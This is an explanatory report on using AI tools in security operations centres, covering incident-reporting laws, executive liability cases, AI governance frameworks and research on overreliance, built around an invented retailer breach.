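Whether a team should rely on a tool depends on how often the tool is wrong. The phishing trial allows a rough calculation. Suppose analysts working alone miss 17% of attacks, and with the agent they catch every attack it flags but miss 46% of those it wrongly clears. They would miss more attacks with the agent than without it only if it wrongly cleared more than about 37% of attacks (0.37 × 0.46 ≈ 0.17). Real analysts wouldn't catch every flagged attack, so the true threshold is lower, but a tool can regularly mislead analysts and still reduce the number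 of attacks they miss.

Without such help, many alerts go uninvestigated. ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* reports on a survey by Dropzone AI, which sells software that investigates alerts. Respondents' organisations never investigated 55% of their alerts, and only 2% of organisations fully investigated all of them. British firms had the highest adoption of AI but investigated the smallest share of alerts. A Dropzone executive attributed this to chatbots that do nothing until someone asks them a question. Dropzone sells an alternative to those chatbots, but the explanation is plausible.

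An unread alert can delay a decision for months. *CORTEX* (2025) gives the example of the breach at the US retailer Target, which received warnings but lost them among many others. It also cites a 2025 IBM report in which organisations took 241 days to identify and contain a breach.

Attackers can now do a lot of damage much faster. In Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks*, Bromiley describes an intrusion that went from exploring the network to spreading across it within minutes. Defenders have traditionally relied on this stage being slow. Bromiley suspected the attacker had used AI to write the scripts, but had no proof.

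Delay also changes the retailer's calculation. Suppose the CISO believes there is a 15% chance of an attacker but waits for an analyst to repeat the tool's work by hand. During the wait, the avoidable loss falls from $6m to $3m, which raises the threshold for closing the system from 10% to 20%. Even if the analyst confirms the 15% estimate, closing the system is no longer worth the $0.6m it would cost.

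## Disclosure deadlines and personal accountability

A CISO can sometimes delay shutting down a system until an analyst has checked the evidence, but several laws require companies to report an attack within hours or days, often before anyone knows what the attacker did. Each deadline usually starts with a judgement about how serious the incident is, and that judgement often depends on a summary or loss estimate.

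| Rule | Who must report | What starts the deadline | First report due | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Companies that file reports with the US securities regulator | The company decides the incident is material | 4 business days | In force, under review |
| NIS2 | Mainly medium and large organisations in certain sectors in the EU | The organisation becomes aware of a significant incident | 24 hours | In force, through national laws |
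| DORA | Financial firms in the EU | The firm classifies the incident as major | 4 hours | In force |
| GDPR | Organisations responsible for personal data | The organisation becomes aware of a data breach | 72 hours | In force, changes proposed |
| CIRCIA | US critical infrastructure organisations | The organisation reasonably believes a serious incident has occurred | 72 hours | Not yet in force |

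### Materiality and the SEC's four days

US public companies use Form 8-K to report important events between their regular financial reports. Item 1.05, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023, covers material cybersecurity incidents. The SEC uses the Supreme Court's test from *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), under which a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

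The company makes this decision, and the rule doesn't say which officer must take part. The facts usually come from the CISO, who may not tell executives about every incident. Austin's *Whose data breach is it anyway?* reports a survey by the security company VikingCloud in which 48% of security leaders said they had kept at least one material incident from their own leadership within the year.

The four business days start when the company decides the incident is material, not when it discovers the attack. If it decides on a Thursday, the filing is due the following Wednesday, assuming no public holidays. A company can't avoid the deadline by putting off the decision, because the rule requires it to decide "without unreasonable delay" after discovery. The US Attorney General can allow a later filing if disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

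The filing must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or reasonably likely material impact. If some of this is unknown, the company must say so in the filing and add the information within four business days of learning it. The retailer can therefore use the accurate version of its summary and state that it doesn't know whether data left its systems.

A single loss figure can distort the decision about materiality. Suppose the retailer has an annual profit of $40m. At a 15% chance of an attacker, the expected loss is $0.9m, or about 2% of that profit, but a $20m loss would take half of it, and investors might want to know about that risk. The expected loss helps the company decide whether to close the order system, but to judge materiality it also needs the range of possible losses. The SEC also expects companies to consider harm that is hard to price, such as damage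 to their reputation and customer relationships.

In 2021, the SEC fined the insurance company First American Financial almost $500,000 over its handling of a flaw that had exposed customer documents. Its security staff had found the flaw months before a journalist reported it, but the executives who approved the company's public statements hadn't been told. The case didn't involve AI, but an AI summary could leave out the same kind of fact.

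### Attempts to change the SEC rule

Five banking and financial associations petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to withdraw Item 1.05. One of their reasons, according to LexBlog, was that public disclosure conflicts with confidential reporting to other authorities. In January 2026, SEC Chairman Paul Atkins asked for comments on changing the agency's disclosure rules, and the associations repeated their request in April, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations offer recommendations for revising SEC cybersecurity disclosures* (2026).

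If the SEC keeps the rule, the associations want explicit legal protection for companies' forward-looking statements about cyber incidents, according to freewritings.law. That protection could matter for loss estimates, which are often predictions. But a request for comments doesn't change a rule, and Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* still listed the four-day filing among companies' duties in September 2026.

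### The EU's staged reports

NIS2 is an EU directive on cybersecurity in sectors such as energy, health and digital services. Article 23, in the official text on EUR-Lex, treats an incident as significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. Organisations then report in stages:

- Within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, they send an early warning that indicates whether they suspect a malicious act.
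- Within 72 hours of becoming aware, they send an initial assessment of its severity and impact.
- Within a month of that assessment, they send a final report that includes the likely cause. If the incident is still going on, they send a progress report instead and the final report later.

According to *NIS 2 Directive Preamble 101 to 110*, the early warning should contain only the information needed to make the authority aware of the incident and let the organisation get help. Under Article 23, notifying the authorities doesn't in itself increase an organisation's liability. Both make it easier for organisations to report early and admit what they don't know.

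The invented retailer would probably fall outside NIS2 if it sold only its own goods, but the directive covers many online marketplaces, where other businesses sell to customers. For marketplaces, a 2024 EU implementing regulation treats an incident as significant if it could cause a direct financial loss above €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. Almost all of the retailer's loss range is above €500,000. But if a tool estimated the loss at €400,000, staff might decide they didn't have to report the incident, even though other criteria could still require a report.

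The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies to banks, insurers and other financial firms. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (European Commission, 2025) requires a first notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after the firm becomes aware of it. If the firm classifies the incident as major after those 24 hours, it has four hours from the classification. A summary that made an incident look minor could therefore delay the report for days, although the authorities might later ask why the classification took so long.

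An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the first notification, even if nothing has changed. The final report is due a month after the latest intermediate one and must include direct and indirect costs. For some attacks, that is too soon to estimate these costs reliably, as UnitedHealth's early estimates showed.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU law most likely to apply to the retailer's customer database. It requires the retailer to notify a regulator of a breach within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. An intruder who views customer data has caused a breach, even if no copy leaves the network. A CISO who reads "There is no evidence that data left" may mistakenly conclude there is nothing to report.

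### What the Digital Omnibus would change

An attack can trigger several of these duties at once. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments that includes a single EU portal for incident reports. Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package* describes the aim as reporting once and sharing the report with every authority that needs it. According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, the proposal changes where organisations send their NIS2 reports, but not what information they must include or their duty to report promptly.

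The industry group DIGITALEUROPE wants the changes to go further. In *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), it asks for one reporting template and complains that inconsistent deadlines force companies to send updates too early.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). It prefers a separate portal in each member state. Its text would also extend the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and require companies to notify the regulator only when a breach is likely to put people at high risk, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). Companies would have an extra day to check a summary, but a summary that understated the risk could more easily lead them not to report the breach.

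These changes aren't law. The European Parliament still had to adopt its own position before negotiations could start, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

### The unfinished US rule

The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law in 2022, but its reporting duties depend on a rule that CISA has not yet finalised. The 2024 proposal would require covered organisations to report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. CISA estimated that the proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*.

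CISA sent the final CIRCIA rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form*. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. The final rule may differ from the proposal because CISA received many requests for clearer definitions and less paperwork.

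### Where an AI error enters a report

| Report | How a summary is used | How a loss estimate is used | What an error could cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Form 8-K | To describe what happened and when | To judge materiality and likely impact | A late filing or a misleading statement to investors |
| NIS2 | To judge whether an attack was malicious and how severe it is | To judge whether the incident is significant | No early warning, or a wrong assessment of severity |
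| DORA | To classify and describe the incident | To help classify it, then to report its cost | A late first notification or a cost that later proves wrong |
| GDPR | To describe the breach and its likely consequences | Little direct use | No notice to the regulator or the people affected |
| CIRCIA, as proposed | To decide whether the incident is serious and describe it | To help describe its impact | A missed report or a later correction |

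An overstatement can do damage too. If the retailer's summary wrongly said that an intruder "copied the customer database" and the company repeated this in a Form 8-K, investors might sell their shares over a theft that never happened. Correcting the filing wouldn't reverse the losses of those who had already sold.

### Drafts and prompts as evidence

After an attack, customers or investors may sue. US court rules let each side demand relevant electronic records from the other, and a company that expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve them. These records can include prompts, AI drafts and earlier versions of a summary. If the retailer's first draft included the phrase "in the available logs" and the executive version didn't, a lawyer could ask who removed it and why. The records could also help the company by showing that the omission was accidental.

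Companies can sometimes withhold documents prepared for their lawyers or for a lawsuit. *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* recommends bringing lawyers into incident assessments so that the work forms part of a legally protected investigation. But involving a lawyer isn't always enough. After a 2019 breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over an outside investigator's report even though a law firm had directed the work. The court found that the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway. Summaries that a SOC's software writes for every incident look even more like ordinary business records.

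The first court decisions on whether AI conversations are protected from disclosure reached different results. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge in New York ruled that a defendant's exchanges with the AI assistant Claude weren't protected, because Claude isn't a lawyer and the defendant had used it without direction from his lawyers. In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), a federal judge in Michigan refused to order a woman representing herself to hand over records of her ChatGPT use in the case. Neither case involved a security incident, and neither decision binds other courts.

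Deleting a conversation may not remove every copy. In May 2025, the court in *The New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT records that it would normally have deleted. The order exempted some business customers and stopped applying to new records that September. A company that uses an AI tool therefore needs to know what both the supplier and its own systems store.

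CISA's proposal under CIRCIA would separately require organisations to keep data and records about a reported incident for at least two years.

### What the Sullivan case decided

Two US cases have shaped how CISOs think about personal liability. Neither turned on the use of AI.

Joe Sullivan was Uber's chief security officer in 2016, when hackers took data about some 57 million users and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its programme for rewarding people who report flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. Uber didn't tell the FTC about the breach at the time.

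In its 2020 complaint, the US Justice Department alleged that Sullivan edited his team's summary of the incident before it went to Uber's new chief executive, removing details of the data the hackers had taken.

In October 2022, a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony. He received three years of probation. A federal appeals court upheld the convictions in March 2025. It rejected his argument that there was no felony to conceal because the agreement with the hackers authorised their access after the fact.

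The case established that a security chief can commit a crime by hiding a breach from a government investigation, but it didn't make every late or inaccurate report a crime. The obstruction charge required a corrupt purpose, and the other charge required Sullivan to know about a felony and take steps to conceal it. A CISO who repeats an AI tool's mistake in good faith is in a very different position from Sullivan. The court had no reason to decide how carefully a CISO must check a summary, or whether careless reliance on one could lead to a civil penalty.

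### What the SolarWinds case left undecided

SolarWinds makes software for managing computer networks. In 2020, it discovered that attackers had hidden malicious code in its updates, which gave them a way into customers' systems. The SEC sued the company and its security chief, Tim Brown, in October 2023 and accused them of misleading investors about the company's security.

In July 2024, a federal judge in New York dismissed most of the case, including the claims about what SolarWinds told investors after the attack. The judge also rejected the SEC's attempt to treat cybersecurity measures as "internal accounting controls", which the law requires companies to maintain. The judge allowed fraud claims to proceed against SolarWinds and Brown over a security statement on the company's website. The statement described strong password and access controls, while internal documents described serious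 weaknesses.

Routine records can become evidence. The SEC's complaint quoted a 2018 presentation, shared with Brown, in which an engineer called the company's remote access set-up "not very secure". An AI-written risk ranking that listed the same weakness could also be used as evidence, as could a briefing that omitted it.

The SEC dropped the case in November 2025 and can't bring the same claims again. It said the dismissal didn't necessarily reflect its position on other cases. No court decided whether Brown had committed fraud. The court's 2024 ruling suggests that a security chief may face a fraud claim over a specific public statement that internal evidence contradicts, but other judges don't have to follow it.

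NIS2 requires an organisation's management body to approve and oversee its security measures, and member states must make it possible to hold that body liable for failures. A CISO who isn't part of the management body may still face consequences under employment or national law.

### How the EU AI Act treats security tools

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which Annex III lists by use. One category covers safety components in critical infrastructure, such as electricity, water and important digital services. Recital 55 states that components intended solely for cybersecurity shouldn't count as safety components, but a recital explains how to read the law and doesn't create a separate exemption.

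A tool that only summarises intrusions at a water company would probably fall outside this category. Because of the word "solely", a product that detects intruders and also shuts down pumps when the pressure rises might fall within it.

The high-risk categories in Annex III also include systems intended to monitor and evaluate employees' behaviour, so a tool that scores staff as possible insider threats needs a separate legal check. The retailer's tools for summarising incidents, ranking vulnerabilities and estimating losses probably aren't high-risk.

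Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, ignore or override that output, and stop the system. The article also explicitly requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness may not be enough to prevent mistakes like those in Microsoft's phishing trial.

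These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in a separate part of the Omnibus package, which received final approval on 29 June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in the National Law Review, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

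### NIST's draft guidance

The US has no equivalent law for these tools, but NIST has drafted voluntary guidance. It released a preliminary draft of its *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Cyber AI Profile) in December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. The draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI.

The part on defence discusses the opportunities and problems of using AI in security work. It links them to the outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, which many organisations already use to plan their security, and suggests which outcomes to prioritise. A CISO could use it to find where an AI tool affects existing procedures. It doesn't set a maximum error rate for incident summaries, so each organisation has to decide how thoroughly to check a summary before using it in a legal filing.

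## How leaders keep their own judgement in the decision

NIST's draft leaves each organisation to decide how to check AI output, and the simplest rule is to require a person's signature. A signature records who is responsible, but it doesn't make an error easier to see. The retailer's CISO could read "There is no evidence that data left" carefully, sign the page and still not know about the missing logs.

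### What an approver needs

An approver needs enough time, the evidence behind the output, and the authority to refuse. Someone who approves 100 items in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each, while respondents to Prophet Security's survey said a thorough investigation takes about 45 minutes. If the retailer would blame its CISO for a needless $0.6m closure but not for a theft that the summary failed to mention, the CISO has a strong reason to leave the system open.

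People who approve an AI system's decisions may still miss its mistakes. Analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial could read each email and overrule the AI agent, yet they missed 46% of the attacks it had wrongly marked as safe.

A company can measure how often its approvers catch errors by adding known errors to summaries of closed incidents and counting the ones they find. Twenty errors would be too few for a precise estimate. If approvers caught 11 of them, their true rate could be anywhere from about a third to three quarters.

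### Recording a judgement first

Cognitive forcing means making people think before they accept advice, for example by having them write down their own answer first. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists or must consider a second diagnosis before settling on one.

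*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested different ways of presenting advice from a simulated AI. The researchers analysed the answers of 199 online workers, who looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. The AI was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer before they saw the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it.

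| Share who chose the right ingredient | No AI | Advice and explanation | Advice with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, a forcing step more than tripled the share of right answers, but people without AI still did much better. Overall accuracy barely changed. Judging by the averages, people with a forcing step did slightly worse when the AI was right (roughly 67% compared with 72%). The three forcing steps didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting.

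On the full task, which included choosing a replacement, the forcing steps clearly helped only people who enjoy demanding mental work. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that participants disliked the steps, but quotes a suggestion that professionals may tolerate them better when the stakes are high.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements of violence risk in psychiatry. Ghosh and colleagues asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some with deliberate errors. One group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

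People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than those who considered changes, but not significantly fewer than the control group. After Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group was less likely than the control group to judge the drafts correctly. They still recommend questions about assumptions, but their results don't show that such questions are better than none.

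The evidence therefore doesn't justify expecting a large reduction in errors. Recording a judgement is still worthwhile because it takes about a minute and makes a change of mind visible. Suppose an analyst tells the retailer's CISO about the database read, and the CISO writes down a 15% chance that an attacker is inside before opening the AI summary. If the CISO lowers the estimate to 5% after reading the summary, they can check what justified the change and see that it was only a search of logs that don't exist.

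### Listing what is missing

A briefing should have a required field for unknowns and missing logs. An entry of "none" should include the name of the person who checked.

A person or program has to know which systems have stopped sending records. *Non-Disruptive Disruption*, by Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, describes this problem at a company where two of the researchers worked in the SOC. Monitoring programs on the company's machines counted as active if they had reported within the past four hours, and as stale if their last report was 4 to 18 hours old. The supplier's data didn't include these labels, so the researchers wrote software to assign them. They then built an LLM tool that finds silent programs, suggests a repair and drafts an email to the machine's owner for a person to approve.

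If the retailer applied the same rule to its outbound traffic sensor, the sensor would count as stale four hours into the six-hour gap. Software could then copy the warning into every briefing about that period.

A required field also helps keep the warning in each rewrite. The warning passes through three steps between the draft and the spoken briefing. If the field raised the chance of the warning being kept at each step from 80% to 95%, it would reach the CISO about 86% of the time instead of half (0.95³ ≈ 0.86).

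### Tracing the claims that matter

Nobody has time to check every claim in a summary during an incident. The CISO can identify the two or three that matter by asking of each, "If this were false, would I decide differently?" An analyst then checks those claims against the original records.

Leaders should check reassuring claims first, because false assurances misled both LLMs and Microsoft's phishing analysts more than false alarms did. Liu and Gao recommend verifying a tool's assurances before an LLM relies on them, and it makes sense for people to do the same.

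People are more likely to check a claim if checking is easy. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* argues that people choose whether to engage with an AI's explanation. A link in the retailer's summary should therefore open the search and show which hours the logs cover. The reader could then see in seconds that there were no logs to search.

### Asking for the opposing case

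The CISO can also ask a second person to argue for the other choice. This person should work from the original evidence, because two people who read the same summary can miss the same gap. If two reviewers each had a 50% chance of catching an error and worked independently, at least one would catch it 75% of the time, but the second might add nothing if both relied on the same faulty sentence.

None of the experiments above tested a second reviewer in a SOC, so the case for this step rests on reasoning alone. A specific question will probably get a more useful answer than a general request for criticism. At the retailer, the CISO could ask the operations manager, "What harmless activity would explain this database read, and how can we confirm it?"

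### Matching the review to the action

An action that staff can easily undo needs less review beforehand than one they can't. De La Cruz and colleagues limit their governance framework to searches that only read data. They recommend separate rules for isolating devices, disabling accounts, deleting emails and deploying detection rules. The retailer might divide its own actions like this:

| Action | Can staff undo it? | Review |
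|---|---|---|
| Search the logs | There is nothing to undo, but a search can expose private data | Automatic limits and occasional audits |
| Isolate one laptop | Yes, within minutes | Act first, then an analyst reviews within the hour |
| Disable the service account | Yes, but orders may fail in the meantime | An analyst consults the system's owner |
| Close the order system | Staff can reopen it, but can't recover every lost sale | The CISO decides from a one-page briefing |
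| Wipe a server | No, and it may destroy evidence | Two people check the original records |

Waiting belongs in this comparison too. Staff can close the system later, but they can't retrieve data that an intruder copies in the meantime.

### A one-page briefing

The retailer could put the results of these checks on one page. Here is how it might look at 03:30, with invented details added to the case:

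| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision and deadline | Should we close the order system while we investigate? Decide by 04:00. |
| What we know | A service account read the customer database at 02:10 (database log). The order system is open. |
| What we don't know | Whether data left the network. Whether an attacker is still inside. |
| Missing evidence | Outbound traffic logs from 21:00 to 03:00. A search found no transfers, but it had no records to search. |
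| CISO's estimate before the AI summary | 15% chance that an attacker is inside |
| Estimate now | 15%. The summary contains no new evidence. |
| Cost of closing | $0.6m for a day |
| Cost of staying open | If an attacker is inside, $0.5m to $20m (90% range), with an average of about $6m |
| Decision threshold | About 10% |
| Claims checked | The database read is confirmed. The scanner reports that vulnerability B is fixed, but nobody has confirmed that the server restarted. |
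| Opposing case | A scheduled job could explain the read. The operations manager is checking the schedule. |
| Recommendation | Close now. Review at 05:00, or sooner if the schedule explains the read. |

The missing logs now reach the CISO, so the estimate stays at 15%, above the threshold for closing. The page also states what evidence would reverse the decision, so nobody has to defend the closure after the facts change.

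### What the checks cost in an emergency

Checking takes time that an attacker can use. Suppose each hour of delay adds $1m to the loss if an attacker is inside. If the chance of that is 15%, an hour of delay costs $150,000 on average, or $2,500 a minute. Believing the misleading summary would cost $0.3m in expected loss, so a check pays for itself if its chance of preventing that mistake, multiplied by $0.3m, is more than the check costs.

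| Check | Assumed time | Expected cost of delay | Chance needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record a judgement first | 1 minute | $2,500 | 1% |
| List missing evidence | 5 minutes | $12,500 | 4% |
| Ask for the opposing case | 10 minutes | $25,000 | 8% |
| Trace three claims | 20 minutes | $50,000 | 17% |

The short checks are worth doing even if they rarely change a decision. Tracing claims is worthwhile only when there is a stronger reason, such as an important assurance that nobody has confirmed.

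The retailer may also be able to close the order system while it checks. If the cost of closing is spread evenly over the day, closing for 36 minutes costs $15,000, while staying open for that time carries an expected loss of $90,000. This works only if staff can reopen the system quickly. Some systems take hours to restart, so a CISO should find out the restart time before an attack.

### Auditing by sample

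These checks help with a single decision. To judge whether a tool is reliable in general, a company can compare a random sample of the tool's past summaries with the original evidence.

Suppose that 5% of summaries contain a serious error, which the company might define as one that could change a decision or a legal report. The chance that 59 randomly chosen summaries all have no serious error is:

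*0.95^59 ≈ 0.048*

This is just under 5%. If auditors find no serious errors in 59 summaries, the company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 5%. The required number comes from:

*n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4, rounded up to 59*

An audit that allows one serious error would need 93 summaries to reach the same conclusion. To support a serious-error rate below 1%, auditors would need 299 summaries with no serious errors.

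The calculation assumes that the auditors catch every serious error. If they catch only half, a clean sample of 59 supports a serious-error rate below about 10% rather than 5%. They therefore need to search the original records for anything the summary omitted, as well as check its citations. At 45 minutes each, 59 checks would take about 44 hours. The company would also have to repeat the audit after a major change to the model or the prompt, because the old result may no longer apply.

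A random sample of summaries gives little evidence of how well the tool handles rare, severe incidents. Suppose a SOC writes 1,000 summaries a year and 10 of them describe severe incidents. A sample of 59 would contain none of those 10 about 54% of the time. If the tool got only those 10 wrong, its overall error rate would be 1%. People should check every summary of a severe incident, as well as the random sample. A SOC with 42 incidents a year, like the one Teuwen and Zambon studied, could check every summary.

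### Two governance frameworks

A company also needs rules for when a tool may take on more work. In the framework De La Cruz and colleagues published in May 2026, the AI proposes a database query based on an approved template. Separate software, called a broker, checks the user's permissions, the period covered, the number of rows and any sensitive fields before allowing the query to run. The system records each step, from the original request to the analyst's conclusion.

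A tool moves through five stages:

- Stage 0 is a review with artificial data.
- Stage 1 is a controlled trial outside the live environment.
- Stage 2 is a pilot with limited live data, analyst oversight and no automated response.
- Stage 3 is controlled use by trained analysts.
- Stage 4 lets AI agents propose changes to the query templates, tests and policies, which people must review.

A review board decides whether a tool may move to the pilot and then to live use. A tool should not advance if its audit logs are missing, its permissions are excessive, its costs are unstable or its deployment can't be reversed. The CISO or another executive sponsor sets the acceptable level of risk and approves live use. Other named people are responsible for the templates, permissions and analyst training.

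The framework also sets targets for early tests. At least 95% of queries should match the structure of the database, and the broker should block every unsafe request testers plant. Passing would show only that the broker stops the attacks the testers thought of. De La Cruz and colleagues haven't shown that the framework improves security in a working SOC, and they propose replays of past incidents, simulated attacks and live pilots to test this.

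*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) defines five levels of AI autonomy. At level 0, people do everything. At level 1, the AI makes recommendations. At level 2, it prepares actions but needs approval for critical ones. At level 3, it carries out defined tasks and people step in for exceptions. At level 4, it runs most of the work while people audit it and set policy.

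They express autonomy as a number, normally from 0 to 1:

*autonomy = 1 − (w₁ × complexity + w₂ × risk) × (1 − trust)*

The weights *w₁* and *w₂* reflect how much complexity and risk matter. Trust is a weighted average of the AI's explainability, past performance and certainty.

Suppose the retailer rates closing the order system at 0.5 for complexity and 0.9 for risk, and gives each a weight of 0.5. If trust is 0.9, autonomy is 0.93, which is level 4. The formula would let the AI close the system with little oversight, although Mohsin and colleagues write elsewhere that critical decisions should stay with people. Complete trust gives an autonomy of 1 however risky the action is. The formula also has no term for whether staff can undo the action, and an explanation that is convincing but wrong still raises the trust score. The levels are useful for discussing who does what, but a company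 shouldn't use the formula to set permissions.

Mohsin and colleagues tested their framework in simulated attacks on a port, using an LLM assistant called CyberAlly. They report that false alarms fell from 70% to 35%, investigations from three hours to one, and average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes. Analysts sometimes had to reverse blocks that CyberAlly imposed by mistake.

These improvements are large, but practice may explain some of them, and the drop in false alarms doesn't measure how many real attacks the assistant dismissed. Analysts checked everything at first and later intervened only when they thought it necessary. Mohsin and colleagues see this as trust the assistant had earned, but it could also be the habit of skipping reviews that a SOC manager described in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. Regular audits would help tell the two apart.

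The same number means different things in the two frameworks. At stage 4 of the framework by De La Cruz and colleagues, people still review the AI's output, while level 4 of the other framework removes most human involvement. A CISO who hears that a supplier's product is "level 4" should ask which framework the supplier means.

### Introducing a tool with the people who use it

In fieldwork by Hahn and colleagues, two graduate students worked with the security team in a multinational company's SOC between July and November 2025. They observed for about a month, then handled alerts and helped to track monitoring programs. With the analysts, they built LLM tools for finding an incident's cause, writing log searches and locating silent monitoring programs.

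This approach revealed problems that a supplier might have missed. The security supplier's AI query tool couldn't use some internal information because the company didn't share it. The researchers' version could, but analysts first had to write down search methods they normally kept in their heads. They were willing, but the work stalled until the SOC director formally required it. Early users also didn't understand what data the tools could access, so the researchers changed the interface and let analysts add information.

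A month after the researchers left, two of the three analysts they asked said the tools were still in use. According to the researchers, one said the team used them when needed and that they "help us learn more". That suggests people found the tools useful, but the sample is tiny, and the study covered one company and didn't compare decisions made with and without the tools. The researchers had also helped to build the tools they were assessing.

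### Keeping the skill to work without the tool

If a tool does most of the investigating, analysts may lose the skills they need to check its work. This is a particular problem at level 4 of Mohsin and colleagues' framework, where people audit investigations but no longer carry them out.

There is little direct evidence from security on how AI support affects leaders' judgement. Hahn and colleagues call for research on how relying on LLMs affects analysts' skills and judgement over time. Liu and Gao cite work outside security in which people with fluent AI assistance felt they understood a subject well but learned the least.

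The closest measured evidence comes from medicine. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

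That is six fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 100 examinations, even though the doctors were experienced. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. Security analysts also do very different work, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to them. The result is still a good reason to measure analysts' skills before and after a company adopts a tool.

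One way to preserve human judgement is to have a team investigate a closed incident from its original logs every few months, with the AI switched off. Someone who knows the case would list the important facts in advance, then record how many the team finds and how long it takes. The company should use a different incident of similar difficulty each time, because people remember old answers, and should run the first exercise before introducing the tool.

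An exercise that takes four analysts three hours, run four times a year, uses 48 working hours. None of these studies tested whether such exercises prevent a loss of skill, but the exercises would at least reveal one, and they prepare the team for an attack during which the AI service is unavailable. The retailer could use a copy of the data from its own incident, remove six hours of outbound logs, and see whether anyone reports that they are missing.
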